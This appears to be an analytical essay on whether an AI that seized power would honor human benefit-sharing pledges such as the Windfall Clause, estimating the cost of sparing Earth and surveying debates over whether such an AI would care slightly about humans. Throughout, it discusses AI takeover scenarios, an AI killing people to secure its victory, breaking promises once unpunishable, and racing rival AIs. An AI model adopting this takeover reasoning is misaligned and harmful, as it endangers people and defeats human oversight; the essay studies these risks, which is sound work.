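# Whether a misaligned AI that took over would have reason to honor human sharing agreements

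## The agreement, the winner who never signed it, and the size of the share

A sharing pledge is a commitment, made before anyone knows who will control advanced AI, that the winner will give others a stated share of the gains. Companies could make such a pledge to the public, and states could make one to each other. The people who design these agreements mostly have a human winner in mind, such as a firm that earns a large part of the world's income or a government that pulls far ahead of its rivals. But some researchers think an AI with goals nobody intended could itself end up in control, and it might have no reason to honor an agreement that humans made among themselves.

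### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out one sharing pledge in detail. An AI firm that chooses to sign the Clause promises to donate part of its profits, but only if they reach a historically unprecedented level. The firm's contract is with a "distributor", an organization that would receive the money and spend it for the common good, at home and abroad.

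The firm's payment depends on its annual profit as a fraction of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. Under the proposed schedule, which resembles an income tax, the firm gives nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product, 1% on the slice between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the slice between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. If a signatory earns $5 trillion in 2060 and world product is $268 trillion, it owes about $24 billion on the second slice and $464 billion on the third. The total is roughly $488 billion, or about a tenth of its profit. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world product, so it would have owed nothing.

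The Clause depends on courts for enforcement. If the distributor takes on duties of its own, such as publicizing the firm's gifts, the Clause is an ordinary contract. If it does not, O'Keefe and colleagues point to promissory estoppel, which lets American courts enforce a promise that others could be expected to rely on. These courts apply it generously to charitable pledges. A distributor could therefore sue a firm that failed to pay, but how much it would recover is less clear. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a forum post, warns that English courts might strike out a term meant to secure adequate damages if they saw it as in effect a penalty.

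Two recent promises look similar, but neither commits whoever ends up controlling advanced AI to share the benefits of that control. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged in March to grant $1 billion over the next year, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount* (2026).

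### Why sign before the winner is known

Nobody is sure who will build advanced AI, or when or where. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) argues that this uncertainty makes a sharing scheme attractive to most parties, for the same reason that people buy insurance. Each party agrees to give up a little of a vast prize if it wins in return for a little of it if it loses, which is usually a good trade.

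Whether the trade is good depends on how the party values resources. For example, two rivals each have an even chance of getting all 100 units of a resource, and the loser gets none. They consider a pledge under which the winner gives the loser one unit.

Suppose first that both have linear values, meaning that twice the resources are twice as good. Neither then gains anything by signing the pledge. Without it, each has an even chance of 100 units or nothing, and signing changes that to an even chance of 99 units or one. Both gambles are worth 50 units.

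Now suppose that both sides have diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit adds less value than the one before. For example, the value of a holding might be the square root of its size. Without the pledge, the gamble is worth half of √100, which is 5. With the pledge, it is worth half of (√99 + √1), or about 5.47, so a 1% pledge improves both sides' prospects by more than 9%.

The two sides have to agree on this insurance before they know who will win. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026) argues that the United States and China should both prefer a commitment to share over the straight gamble while each is unsure which of them would come out on top, and that the chance is gone once they know. (Forethought is a research organization, and finm is the forum name of the post's author.) The longer paper behind that post, Forethought's *Should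 We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, describes the alternative as a world in which one power pulls ahead and the losers "end up empty-handed". *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) had made the more general point that agents with different values who compete for power may each expect to do better from a compromise than from a winner-takes-all fight.

Companies would also have to consider the price. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter conference version of the proposal, supposes that a firm has a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060 and would then owe $488 billion every year forever. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that obligation would cost the firm about $650 million in expectation, some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave away in 2015. A large company could consider paying that much, but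 the expected cost would be far higher for a firm that could already see the windfall coming.

If one of the earlier rivals with diminishing returns wins, it holds 100 units, which are worth 10 to it. Handing over the share it promised would reduce that value to 9.95. The loss is small, but the winner no longer needs the protection it got in exchange, so it needs some reason other than the original bargain to keep its promise.

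A winner with linear values would lose exactly 1% of what it cares about, and it would not consider any amount negligible just because it already had so much. Linear values remove the insurance motive for a deal, but linear agents can still have reason to make some deals. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes people who value two goods linearly and value the private one a thousand times as much as the shared one. By pooling their resources, they each get a million times as much of the shared good, which leaves them a thousand times better off.

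### A winner outside the agreement

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its developers and other humans intended. The winner here is a misaligned AI, or a group of them acting together, that holds effectively all power after a takeover. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, uses a similar definition. It excludes AIs controlled by a human group, and power that AIs gained through deals with humans that the AIs then largely kept. Both exclusions make sense here too. If people control the AI, the winner is human and may well have signed the agreement.

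The victorious AI is the hardest winner to hold to a sharing pledge. Unlike a firm that signs the Windfall Clause, it never agreed to share, and it may not have existed when the parties signed. A signing firm also benefits at once from customer goodwill, easier recruitment, and a lower risk of hostile regulation. The pledge did not even insure the AI against losing, because the signatories never promised a defeated AI a share if humans won. So the rivals' reason to sign in the example does not apply to the AI, even if its values have diminishing returns.

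There would also be no court to enforce the Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues already worry about enforcement in the human case, because a firm that owed a lot of money under the Clause would be one of the most powerful agents in the world, and might bribe or threaten judges or out-litigate everyone. They suggest partial protections, such as giving distributors an ownership stake in the firm, or access to any AI that would give the firm an advantage in litigation. These protections presuppose a working legal system, and so does the trigger for payment. The distributor would calculate what the firm owes from the firm's financial statements and an estimate of world product by a body like the World Bank. A victor with no use for financial accounts would never owe anything under the Clause's wording, so it could honor the pledge only by following the Clause's purpose.

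Some writers doubt that an AI would keep even its own promise. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a web supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a young AI that offers humans a good future in return for being allowed to grow, and argues that nobody could punish it afterward for breaking its word. A promise by the AI raises separate issues, but an AI that promised nothing seems, if anything, even freer to ignore a sharing agreement made by humans.

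### Three sizes of share

"Leaving humans something" covers outcomes that differ enormously in size, and it helps to separate three of them.

A survival share is just enough resources to keep existing humans alive, in their bodies or as uploads. An upload is a person's mind run on a computer after a brain scan. Redwood Research counts uploading as death if the person would not accept it on reflection.

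An Earth share leaves humans in control of a habitable Earth that still gets its sunlight. The victor would have to give up more for this than to keep people alive. An AI with only a slight wish to keep people alive might still boil the oceans as it expanded its industry, and house the survivors in a shelter.

A cosmic share is a substantial fraction, such as 1% or 10%, of all the resources that Earth-originating civilization could reach. Bostrom and colleagues cite estimates of 10^18 to 10^20 reachable stars, assuming no other civilization has claimed them. One percent of that is at least 10^16 stars, whereas an Earth share is one planet and the light of one star.

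An argument that supports one of these may therefore not support the next. Redwood Research guesses that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, so a very weak motive might be enough for that but ten million times too weak to secure a cosmic share. People will also disagree about how much the difference matters. Bostrom and colleagues observe that when a state is rich enough, giving 0.1% instead of 0% matters most, and going from 0.1% to 10% may matter much less. This seems right if the aim is a good life for everyone now alive. Someone who wants as many flourishing lives as possible values resources roughly linearly, so for them nearly everything at stake is in the cosmic share.

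Sharing pledges are mostly about the larger amounts. If a pledge of 10% leaves humanity with only a protected Earth, it has been broken in the sense its signatories would care about, even though nobody has died.

### Two questions and a test

Whether the victor would leave humans anything is a separate question from whether the pledge would be part of its reason for doing so. Most arguments for optimism about the first question don't bear on the second. For example, an AI might keep people alive out of some faint concern for them that it picked up in training. That would be very good news, but it would not show that the pledge had any effect.

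We can answer the second question by asking whether the same victor, in the same position, would have acted the same way if nobody had ever signed the pledge. If so, the pledge did not affect the outcome.

We can apply the test to the size of the share as well as to whether the victor shares at all. Suppose the victor would have left an Earth share in any case, but leaves 1% of everything because that is the figure in the pledge. Then the pledge accounts only for the difference between the two. A victor might also have more than one sufficient reason to share. It might be willing to respect human agreements and also be fond enough of humans to leave them the same amount without a pledge. A philosopher could count the pledge among its reasons, but under the test the pledge made no difference, which is the more useful answer for a government deciding whether to sign.

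A pledge might change events before the takeover, for instance by affecting how developers behave. The victor might then act differently because people signed, without ever treating the pledge as a reason. The test can therefore rule out the pledge as the victor's reason, but passing it doesn't show how the pledge had its effect.

### Two views of rational choice

Several of the proposed reasons depend on how the victor makes decisions, and in particular on which of two broad views describes it better.

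Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act whose effects are best. If Anyone Builds It uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each prisoner serves two years if both stay silent and three if both inform. If only one informs, the informer serves one year and the other serves four. Whatever the other prisoner does, informing takes a year off one's own sentence, so causal decision theory recommends it, even when the prisoners are exact copies who are bound to choose alike. A victorious AI that followed this theory would see the signing of a pledge as a past event it cannot affect. It would leave a share only if doing so had consequences it wanted.

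Logical decision theory is a family of views, including updateless and functional decision theory, on which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. On this view, the two copies will either both stay silent or both inform, and both staying silent is better. Douglas Hofstadter made a similar argument in 1985 under the name "superrationality". An AI that reasoned this way and took over might care about what others had predicted it would do, but only if they could predict it well. Reasoning this way would not make an agent kind or give it a general reason to keep other people's agreements.

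### The candidate reasons

The proposed reasons for a victor to leave humans a share are these:

- The share might cost so little that the victor would hardly notice the loss.
- The victor might care about humans slightly, as a by-product of how developers trained it.
- It might place some value on keeping promises, perhaps including promises that others made.
- It might want a reputation for honoring agreements, with other AIs or with aliens it expects to meet.
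- Civilizations that fared better might pay it to spare us. Some of these might be out of reach of any message, in which case the exchange would be an acausal trade: each side acts on a prediction of what the other would do in return.
- It might suspect that it is in a simulation, run by someone who is watching how it treats the humans in its power.

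## What it would cost the AI to leave humans a share

The simplest of these proposed reasons is that the AI might give up almost nothing by leaving humans a share. To judge this, we need to estimate how much the AI would give up for each size of share, as a fraction of everything it could otherwise have used.

An AI that leaves humans 10% of cosmic resources gives up 10% of them. Its loss from leaving either of the two smaller shares is harder to estimate. Most of that loss is lost time, and only a tiny part is the light that Earth needs, though discussions often begin with the light.

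### Earth's part of the sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions. At Earth's distance d, its light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR², so it receives R²/(4d²) of the Sun's output. With R = 6.4 million meters and d = 150 billion meters, this is about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) uses this fraction as the share of sunlight an AI would lose by leaving a hole for Earth in a shell of solar collectors. Keeping people alive would take much less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Growing their food would take much more, but still only a small part of Earth's sunlight.

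Both figures are fractions of one star's output, and the victor could reach many stars. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) estimates that a civilization expanding at close to the speed of light could reach at most about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. At a tenth of that speed, it would reach a thousandth as many, or 10^18 to 10^20 stars, which is the range Bostrom and colleagues cite. Even at the lowest of these numbers, a victor that left humans the entire Sun would give up only a billionth of a billionth of the stars it could reach.

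The AI might also be able to mine the Sun slowly while leaving Earth to humans, and this could keep Earth habitable for longer. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) simulates removing 5 × 10^19 kilograms of matter from the Sun each year. In the simulation, Earth stays in the habitable zone for another 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion.

### The cost of starting later

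The AI would start building its industry on Earth, because the factories are already there. If it didn't mind killing everyone, it could use the oceans for cooling, the biosphere for energy and the crust for metal. It would have to give up most of this to spare Earth.

Waste heat would limit how much industry an AI could run on Earth if it spared the planet. Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, calculates that waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would warm the planet by about 0.7°C. That much heat is nearly a hundred times humanity's present energy use, so industry on Earth would have some room to grow. But a much larger industry would have to grow in space, so an AI that spared Earth might begin its wider expansion later.

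The expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach. Under the standard model of cosmology, light leaving Earth today could eventually reach any galaxy now within 16.5 billion light-years. Ord shows that this radius shrinks by about one light-year every year, once we factor out the stretching of space. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the reachable volume shrinks each year by about 3/16.5 billion, or roughly one part in 5 billion, which is about three galaxies. The fraction lost each year is nearly the same for any travel speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light.

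Redwood Research guesses that keeping humans alive in their bodies would slow the AI's industrial expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. At this rate, a month's delay would lose the AI one part in 60 billion, or about a quarter of a galaxy, and a year's delay would lose it one part in 5 billion.

Redwood Research estimates the other small shares directly as fractions of the AI's resources. It estimates that preserving Earth would take under a billionth, equivalent to a delay of up to five years. It suggests that keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth, equivalent to a delay of less than two days. The table lists these fractions beside the cosmic shares.

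| Share | Price, as a fraction of everything in reach | Delay that would cost as much |
|---|---|---|
| Survival share, as uploads | perhaps 1 in a trillion | under 2 days |
| Survival share, in bodies | probably under 1 in 60 billion, very likely under 1 in 5 billion | 1 month and 1 year |
| Earth share | probably under 1 in a billion | 5 years |
| Cosmic share of 1% | 1 in 100 | 50 million years |
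| Cosmic share of 10% | 1 in 10 | 500 million years |

A 10% share is about 2 billion galaxies. By leaving that share to humans, the AI would lose 500 million times as much as it would from a one-year delay and 6 billion times as much as from a one-month delay.

The estimated rate of loss assumes that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, and Ord warns that the limits may not hold if it doesn't. The length of the delay is much less certain than the rate of loss, and Redwood Research describes its own notes as low-effort and very speculative.

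Delay also wastes energy, because stars burn while nobody collects their light. This may matter little to a victor that could drop matter into black holes, which could release 5.7% of the matter's mass as energy. Stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as starlight.

The AI might also lose nothing extra by sparing Earth while it prepared to expand to other galaxies, if it would have waited that long anyway. Ord points out that a year's delay loses nothing overall if it makes spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion, or raises the chance of success by that much. A careful AI might spend years on research and testing before it sent anything out.

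### Building a swarm around Earth's light

Drescher describes how a Dyson swarm, a collection of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, would darken Earth. The timetable comes from a 2013 plan by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, in which machines take Mercury apart and launch the material as mirrors. Each batch of mirrors powers the production of the next. The machines finish in 31 years and move most of the mass in the last four.

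Earth's sunlight stays almost unchanged through year 27 and falls by a few percent in year 28. Most of the loss comes in the final two or three years. Photosynthesis would then stop, and Drescher expects the surface to freeze within months, although waste heat from the swarm might slow the freezing.

On this schedule, the victor wouldn't have to leave room for sunlight to reach Earth until its industry was already vast. It wouldn't need Earth's matter for the swarm either. The plan uses about half of Mercury, and Drescher notes that much thinner mirrors would need far less, which works out to under 1% of Mercury. Sparing Earth could delay the victor only in the early years, when it still depended on Earth's factories and energy.

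Because industry of this kind grows exponentially, even a large early handicap causes only a modest delay. Going from a few percent of the Sun's light to all of it in three years takes about five doublings, or one every seven months. If sparing Earth left the AI with a tenth of the industry it would otherwise have had when growth at this pace began, it would need a little over three extra doublings to catch up. That would take about two years and lose it less than half a billionth of everything in reach. If its industry doubled every week, it would catch up in just over three weeks. Redwood Research's guess of under a month therefore seems to require very fast growth, but the AI would lose very little by sparing Earth even if growth were slower.

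Once the swarm is nearly complete, the victor has to keep it from blocking Earth's sunlight. Drescher suggests that collectors could steer aside whenever they were about to pass between Earth and the Sun, or that the victor could leave an empty band all the way around the swarm in the plane of Earth's orbit.

Drescher estimates that the band would take up about 0.004% of the swarm's area, but this treats the Sun as a point. The Sun is more than a hundred times as wide as Earth, and Earth gets light from its whole face. At Mercury's distance, the beam that connects the Sun's disc to Earth is about 860,000 kilometers across, compared with 5,000 kilometers if all the light came from the Sun's center. A band that wide takes up about 0.7% of the swarm. But nearly all the light passing through it would miss Earth, and collectors farther out could catch that light, so the unavoidable loss is still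 only 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output.

Another problem is that ordinary orbits can't avoid the band. Every such orbit lies in a plane through the Sun, so a collector on a tilted orbit crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice per circuit. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) describes reflectors flying in stacked, parallel planes to reduce collisions. The same arrangement might keep a band clear for Earth.

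Steering could be simpler. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* warns that a swarm would need active guidance anyway, to stop one collision from setting off a cascade, so the victor might already have most of the equipment. Either method would need upkeep for as long as the swarm lasted. If the victor stopped maintaining the gap, failed collectors would drift into it and Earth would slowly darken.

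### What would raise the price

The figures in the table assume a patient AI. For an AI that discounts the future by 1% a year, getting the whole universe a year late would be as bad as giving up 1% of it would be for a patient AI. Redwood Research worries about AIs for which a month's delay would lose much more than one part in a million of the universe's value. At a discount rate of around 0.001% a year, a month's delay already loses about one part in a million.

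By contrast, impatience makes a cosmic share a smaller sacrifice for the AI. Even at the speed of light, reaching half of the available galaxies takes up to 30 billion years, and an AI with any steady discount rate would place almost no value on resources it got that late. If a pledge let the victor hand over its 10% from the last galaxies it reached, an impatient victor might consider this a smaller sacrifice than keeping people alive now. Redwood Research adds that most kinds of impatience make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI has less to gain from one and more reason to accept a deal with humans.

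An AI could lose much more by protecting humans if it were racing another AI. If two equally powerful AIs have industries that double every month, and one pauses for a month to protect humans, its rival becomes twice as large. If they then divide the universe in proportion to their size, the AI that paused gets a third of it instead of half, and so loses a third of its prospects. A lone victor would lose one part in 60 billion from the same delay.

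If both AIs had paused, neither would have lost ground to the other, so the large sacrifice comes from their failure to coordinate. *On eating the sun* argues that agents competing for resources have a strong incentive to turn the Sun into machines quickly, though one of them might win outright or the strongest might start to coordinate. A victor whose members act together has largely escaped this problem, but people could die in the race before one emerged.

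Leaving humans alone might also be dangerous for the AI. If their freedom created even a one-in-a-million chance that the AI would lose everything, that risk would be as bad for it as a 5,000-year delay. The risk probably matters more for an Earth share than for a survival share, because people who ran their own planet might build a rival AI. That would be much harder for people in a shelter or for uploads on the AI's computers.

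Leaving humans a share should become less dangerous for the AI as it gets stronger. Redwood Research thinks that an AI without total dominance might be somewhat more likely to keep power if it killed most people. But it also thinks that killing fewer people could help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period.

The victor might want Earth's energy early too. Drescher calculates that fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would release about as much energy as the Sun gives off in half a day, and the fissile material in the continental crust would add roughly the same amount. An AI with a Dyson swarm would gain almost nothing from this energy, but one still confined to Earth might value it highly. It might also want to burn the biosphere, which holds much less energy but is easier to use. How much the AI loses by leaving these sources alone depends on how much sooner they would have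 let it expand. If they would have saved it a month, a patient victor without rivals loses only one part in 60 billion, while an impatient or competing AI could lose far more.

### A low price is still a price

All these fractions measure resources. A victor that values resources linearly would lose the same fraction of value, and one with diminishing returns would lose less. With the square-root values of the two rivals in the earlier example, giving up one part in 5 billion of the resources loses only one part in 10 billion of the value, and giving up 10% of the resources loses about 5% of the value.

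Outsiders might even compensate the AI for sparing humans. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that a successful human civilization give ten planets to an AI that spares one. Without such a reward, even a patient and secure AI would lose a little by leaving humans the Earth. If it had no interest in humans, it would not accept the loss just because it was small. Yudkowsky compares this to a man with $170 billion, who doesn't hand over $77 merely because he can afford to.

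## Whether the AI would care about humans even slightly

Caring about humans even slightly might lead an AI that had taken over to honor a sharing agreement, because it would give up so little by granting them one of the smaller shares. How much it would need to care depends on how it combines its values. In the simplest case, it adds them together.

### The weight and the price

Suppose the AI cares about using resources for its own purposes and about whether existing humans survive. It gives survival a weight of w and its own use of resources a weight of 1 − w. If it lets people die and uses all the resources itself, it scores 1 − w. If it spares them, it gives up a fraction c of its resources and scores (1 − w)(1 − c) + w.

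The AI spares humans when w > c(1 − w), where w is the weight it puts on their survival, as a fraction of everything it values, and c is the fraction of its resources it would have to give up to spare them. When w is small, this is practically the same as w > c.

If an Earth share takes a billionth of the AI's resources, a weight of one in a million on human interests is a thousand times larger than it needs to be. The same weight is ten thousand times too small for a cosmic share of 1%.

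However much the AI cared about human survival, that alone would not lead it to give humans a share of the cosmos, because people who are already safe don't become safer by getting more galaxies. The AI would have to value humans having more. If it valued this linearly, it would go to one extreme or the other, keeping every galaxy that it valued more in its own hands than in human hands, which might well be all of them.

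The AI would leave humans a fraction in between only if its values had diminishing returns, for example if it valued each side's holding as the logarithm of its size. If it gave the human holding a weight of one in a million, it would then leave humans a millionth of everything. That is about 20,000 galaxies, far more than the Earth but only a ten-thousandth of what humans would get under a 1% pledge.

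### Christiano's case for slight kindness

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It* with Yudkowsky, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI with no concern for humans at all would kill them because it could use their matter and energy for something else. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the real question was whether an AI would be completely indifferent.

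Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing everyone. With so little to gain, he argued, its decision would depend on any tiny preference it had for or against humans. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People would happily spend far more than that on preserving the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are pretty sure don't exist.

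He thought there were many ways an AI could end up caring a little about a civilization that had created it, interacted with it, and seemed like an important actor in the world. He could see someone putting the probability as low as 50%, but not 10%.

The argument continued under another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), where Christiano used "kindness" to mean respecting the preferences of whatever weak agents exist. He measured it by the fraction of resources an agent would spend on it. He thought humans had some of this kindness even toward cows, since we kill them when it helps us achieve something else but wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small benefit. He was confident that humans would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on weak agents.

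Humans are only one example, but they are the only minds this intelligent that anyone has observed, and nobody designed them to be kind. Christiano pointed out that an AI has at least as many ways to become kind as humans did. It learns by imitating humans, who are known to be kind. Its developers reward it for treating people well, and the people it deals with expect it to seem kind.

Training would also do little to remove a trace of kindness, because spending a millionth of its resources on others would hardly affect the AI's performance. And if the AI's preferences are a messy collection of many parts, each part is another chance for them to include some kindness.

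Christiano understood Yudkowsky to be arguing that human kindness depends on a long list of accidents, such as our ancestors trading favors, living mostly among allies, and using empathy to predict each other. On this view, evolved aliens might have a 5% chance of being kind, and AIs trained by current methods almost none. Christiano answered that nobody had shown these accidents to be unusually favorable to kindness. If ten things each made humans a bit kinder, other minds probably have their own list of such things.

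Christiano was impressed by one argument against his view. Human kindness evolved when our ancestors were not very clever, and evolution had little time to remove it after they became clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. Christiano agreed that an AI would stop being kind if developers trained it long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious liability, but he doubted that ordinary training was like this.

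Language models, the systems behind chatbots, often behave as if they cared about people. One commenter asked Soares why this didn't count against his view. Soares replied that a model can predict what a caring person would say without caring itself. Even if it did care, he thought, it would care about things that only correlate with what humans value, and the correlation would fail once the AI was powerful enough to pursue those things to extremes. The commenter answered that developers also train models to favor some responses over others, which gives them something more like values than prediction alone would.

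The models' behavior is some evidence of a disposition that further training could preserve. But that evidence comes from situations where humans hold power, which would no longer be the case after an AI takeover.

Competition between AIs might also gradually eliminate a slight concern for humans, if AIs that spared nothing for us expanded faster and built more successors. But those AIs would have almost no advantage if their rivals spared only a billionth of their resources. An AI with long-term goals could also behave just like its rivals until the competition was over and only then act on its concern.

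### Arnault's $77

The man with $170 billion in Yudkowsky's comparison is Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, and $77 is the same fraction of his fortune as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. The comparison is about AIs that don't care about humans at all. Yudkowsky adds that if Arnault spent $77 at a time on random things, his money would run out before he reached three billion of them. There are far more possible things than that, so he would be very unlikely to pay for any particular one.

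The weight in the inequality is zero here, so it is too small however few resources leaving Earth alone would take. This was Yudkowsky's only point. He was answering people who thought that AIs would leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so large. He accepts that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, but notes that this depends almost entirely on his wanting to. The analogy therefore doesn't count against Christiano, who was asking whether the AI would want to leave Earth alone.

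Some readers also thought the analogy made the request look stranger than it is. One estimated that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, a share of his wealth more than a million times larger than the share of an AI's resources that Earth's sunlight would represent. Another pointed out that humans would be asking to keep something they already have. He compared them to the founder of a company that made $77 a year, which Arnault seized and built into his fortune. The founder now asks for a pension of $77 a year to avoid starving, and most people would expect Arnault to agree.

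But an AI that took over could feel just as much obligation to earlier AIs, other species, or beings it could create as it does to humans. If it set aside a millionth of its resources for all of them, and each needed a billionth, it could satisfy a thousand. If a million had equal claims, it would have to refuse nearly all of them. Humans would need some special standing with the AI, perhaps because they created it or because they are already alive. Christiano's argument gives reasons to expect this, but they are weaker than his reasons to expect the AI to have some slight kindness toward something.

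### Caring about the wrong thing

Soares thinks making an AI care even slightly about humans would be almost as hard as aligning it completely, if the caring had to survive the AI's own reflection and great power. He and Yudkowsky explain why in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a web supplement to their book.

They doubt that AIs will pick up preferences from whatever concepts appear in their training data, and suspect that doing so is a human quirk. But they consider an AI that did pick up a preference for "free people getting what they want", and would devote a millionth or a billionth of the universe to it. Even then they expect a bad result, because the AI's other preferences would distort this one.

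They compare an AI that wanted to preserve humans to humans who want to preserve nature. Some insect larvae eat the flesh of living animals, and a more capable humanity would probably stop this, or at least supply an anesthetic. The AI would probably want to change some things about humans too.

Even without distortion, the AI could interpret the preference in many ways. It might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might isolate people for their safety and grant each person's wishes, and all but the most cautious would ruin their own minds or lives. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. If it counted nearly all animals as people, it might build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these outcomes as illustrations rather than predictions.

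A larger weight would not solve this problem. Suppose the AI scores human-like things by its own standard, giving living, free people 6 out of 10 and an edited version of them 9. If both options take the same resources, the AI will choose the edited version whether it gives human-like things a weight of a billionth or a half. A larger weight would only make it willing to use more resources on the replacement. For the inequality to predict survival, w has to be the weight the AI gives to these particular people continuing to live more or less as they want.

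Christiano thought this made kindness look harder to get right than it is. If ordinary people tried to help a weaker species and the creatures hated the proposed help, the people would try something else. They would only need to avoid outcomes that the creatures considered as bad as death, which they could do by asking them, and would not need a theory of what the creatures would want after ideal reflection.

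Another participant added that someone worried about getting it wrong could leave the creatures alone. In response, Soares still doubted that an AI would treat humans well, but he moved somewhat toward expecting it to keep existing people alive and warp them instead of killing them.

An AI might also want to leave people alone without caring about their welfare. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that AIs trained on human culture could acquire a respect for the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI wouldn't want to create humans if none existed, but it would respect the boundaries of those who did. This motive is harder to distort, because the AI doesn't have to decide what a good human life is. It would not secure much for humans, though. The commenter imagined humanity living in a virtual world in a tiny corner of the universe, with no prospect of growing.

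Oliver Habryka, another participant in the discussion with Christiano, doubted that any motive of this kind would survive long reflection. He compared it to the way people once cared about the spirits they thought made their plants grow. Their descendants stopped thinking in those terms, without ever deciding to be cruel to the spirits. He expected that on reflection he himself might give no special consideration to whoever happened to be alive in 2022.

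Christiano did not believe that humans would discard 99% of their kindness toward existing agents if they had enough time to think. Another participant argued that an AI with any kindness would steer its reflection away from results that horrified it. Habryka replied that the process might never horrify the AI but could still lead to results that would horrify him. This disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has seen how reflection changes the values of a mind far more capable than ours.

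An AI could also have faint preferences hostile to humans. A reader asked Christiano why an AI that was one trillionth kind might not also take a trillionth as much pleasure in its enemies' suffering, or in having power over others. Christiano agreed that the AI might well care about humans in ways that conflicted with what they wanted. He was arguing only that it would probably not be indifferent. When sparing people takes almost none of the AI's resources, a faint wish to harm them matters as much as a faint wish to help them, so the weight in the inequality could be negative.

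### Slight preferences in a large universe

An AI that cares slightly about humans may not give them even a small fraction of its resources, which is how Christiano measured kindness. A reader of Redwood Research's notes on takeover gave the example that if he valued peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, he would spend his whole fruit budget on peaches rather than 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI might like having humans around but still prefer to have a galaxy, if sparing the humans meant losing it.

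If the AI places a fixed value on humanity's survival, that value becomes a smaller fraction of everything it values as more stars come within its reach. A preference that looked substantial while the AI was confined to Earth could then be far too weak to affect its decisions after it took over.

Another reader of the notes suggested numbers for an AI that cares a little about humans. It counts each human death as a loss of 1, each star it uses for itself as a gain of 1,000, and each star in human hands as a gain of 10. The reader thought such an AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing people but would give them nothing beyond what they needed to live. He was right about the second part, since the AI would lose 990 for every star it gave away.

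The first part doesn't work if a month's delay loses one part in 60 billion of the stars within reach. The AI could make up for eight billion deaths with 8 million stars. If there are 10^18 stars within reach, the lowest estimate, a month's delay loses about 17 million. If there are 10^21, it loses about 17 billion, and the AI would wait only about 20 minutes to save everyone. So an AI can count every death as a loss and still let everyone die in their bodies. On the lowest estimate, it might still keep people as uploads, because that would take a trillionth of the stars, or only a million.

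Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research notes, had a different sort of caring in mind, the aversion to killing that humans often have. He accepted that an AI concerned only with how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to keep the humans who were using some of it. But he thought that even fairly utilitarian people, who judge acts mainly by the total good they produce, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, or kill aliens for their property if leaving them alone meant giving up such a small share of their own resources. An AI with this attitude would accept losing a billionth of its resources, however many stars that was.

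The first reader thought the attitude described humans well but was a poor fit for agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward an AI for results. Greenblatt considered it a fairly natural kind of caring, though not guaranteed.

If Greenblatt is right, a victorious AI's reluctance to kill would not fade as its prospects grew, and that reluctance could secure a survival share for humans. It would do less to secure an Earth share, because people can survive in shelters, and nothing to secure a cosmic share, because the AI can keep the other galaxies for itself without killing anyone.

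### Deaths during the takeover

The argument so far assumes that the AI has already won, when sparing people would take very little of what it has. While the outcome was still in doubt, sparing them could mean giving up much more. Suppose the AI could raise its chance of winning from 90% to 91% by killing most people. If it refrained, it would give up about 1% of everything it could expect to gain, and a concern for humans with a weight of one in a million would be ten thousand times too weak to make it refrain. Christiano, however, thought that even a moderately advanced civilization could make humans almost completely harmless using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

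For this reason, Christiano did not think an indifferent AI gathering resources was the most likely cause of human extinction. He was more worried about a war between AIs, in which one might let people die to get a few days ahead of its rivals. A relatively weak AI might also kill many people by carrying out threats meant to make humans back down, or because it had no other reliable way to stop them from interfering. Overall, he put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

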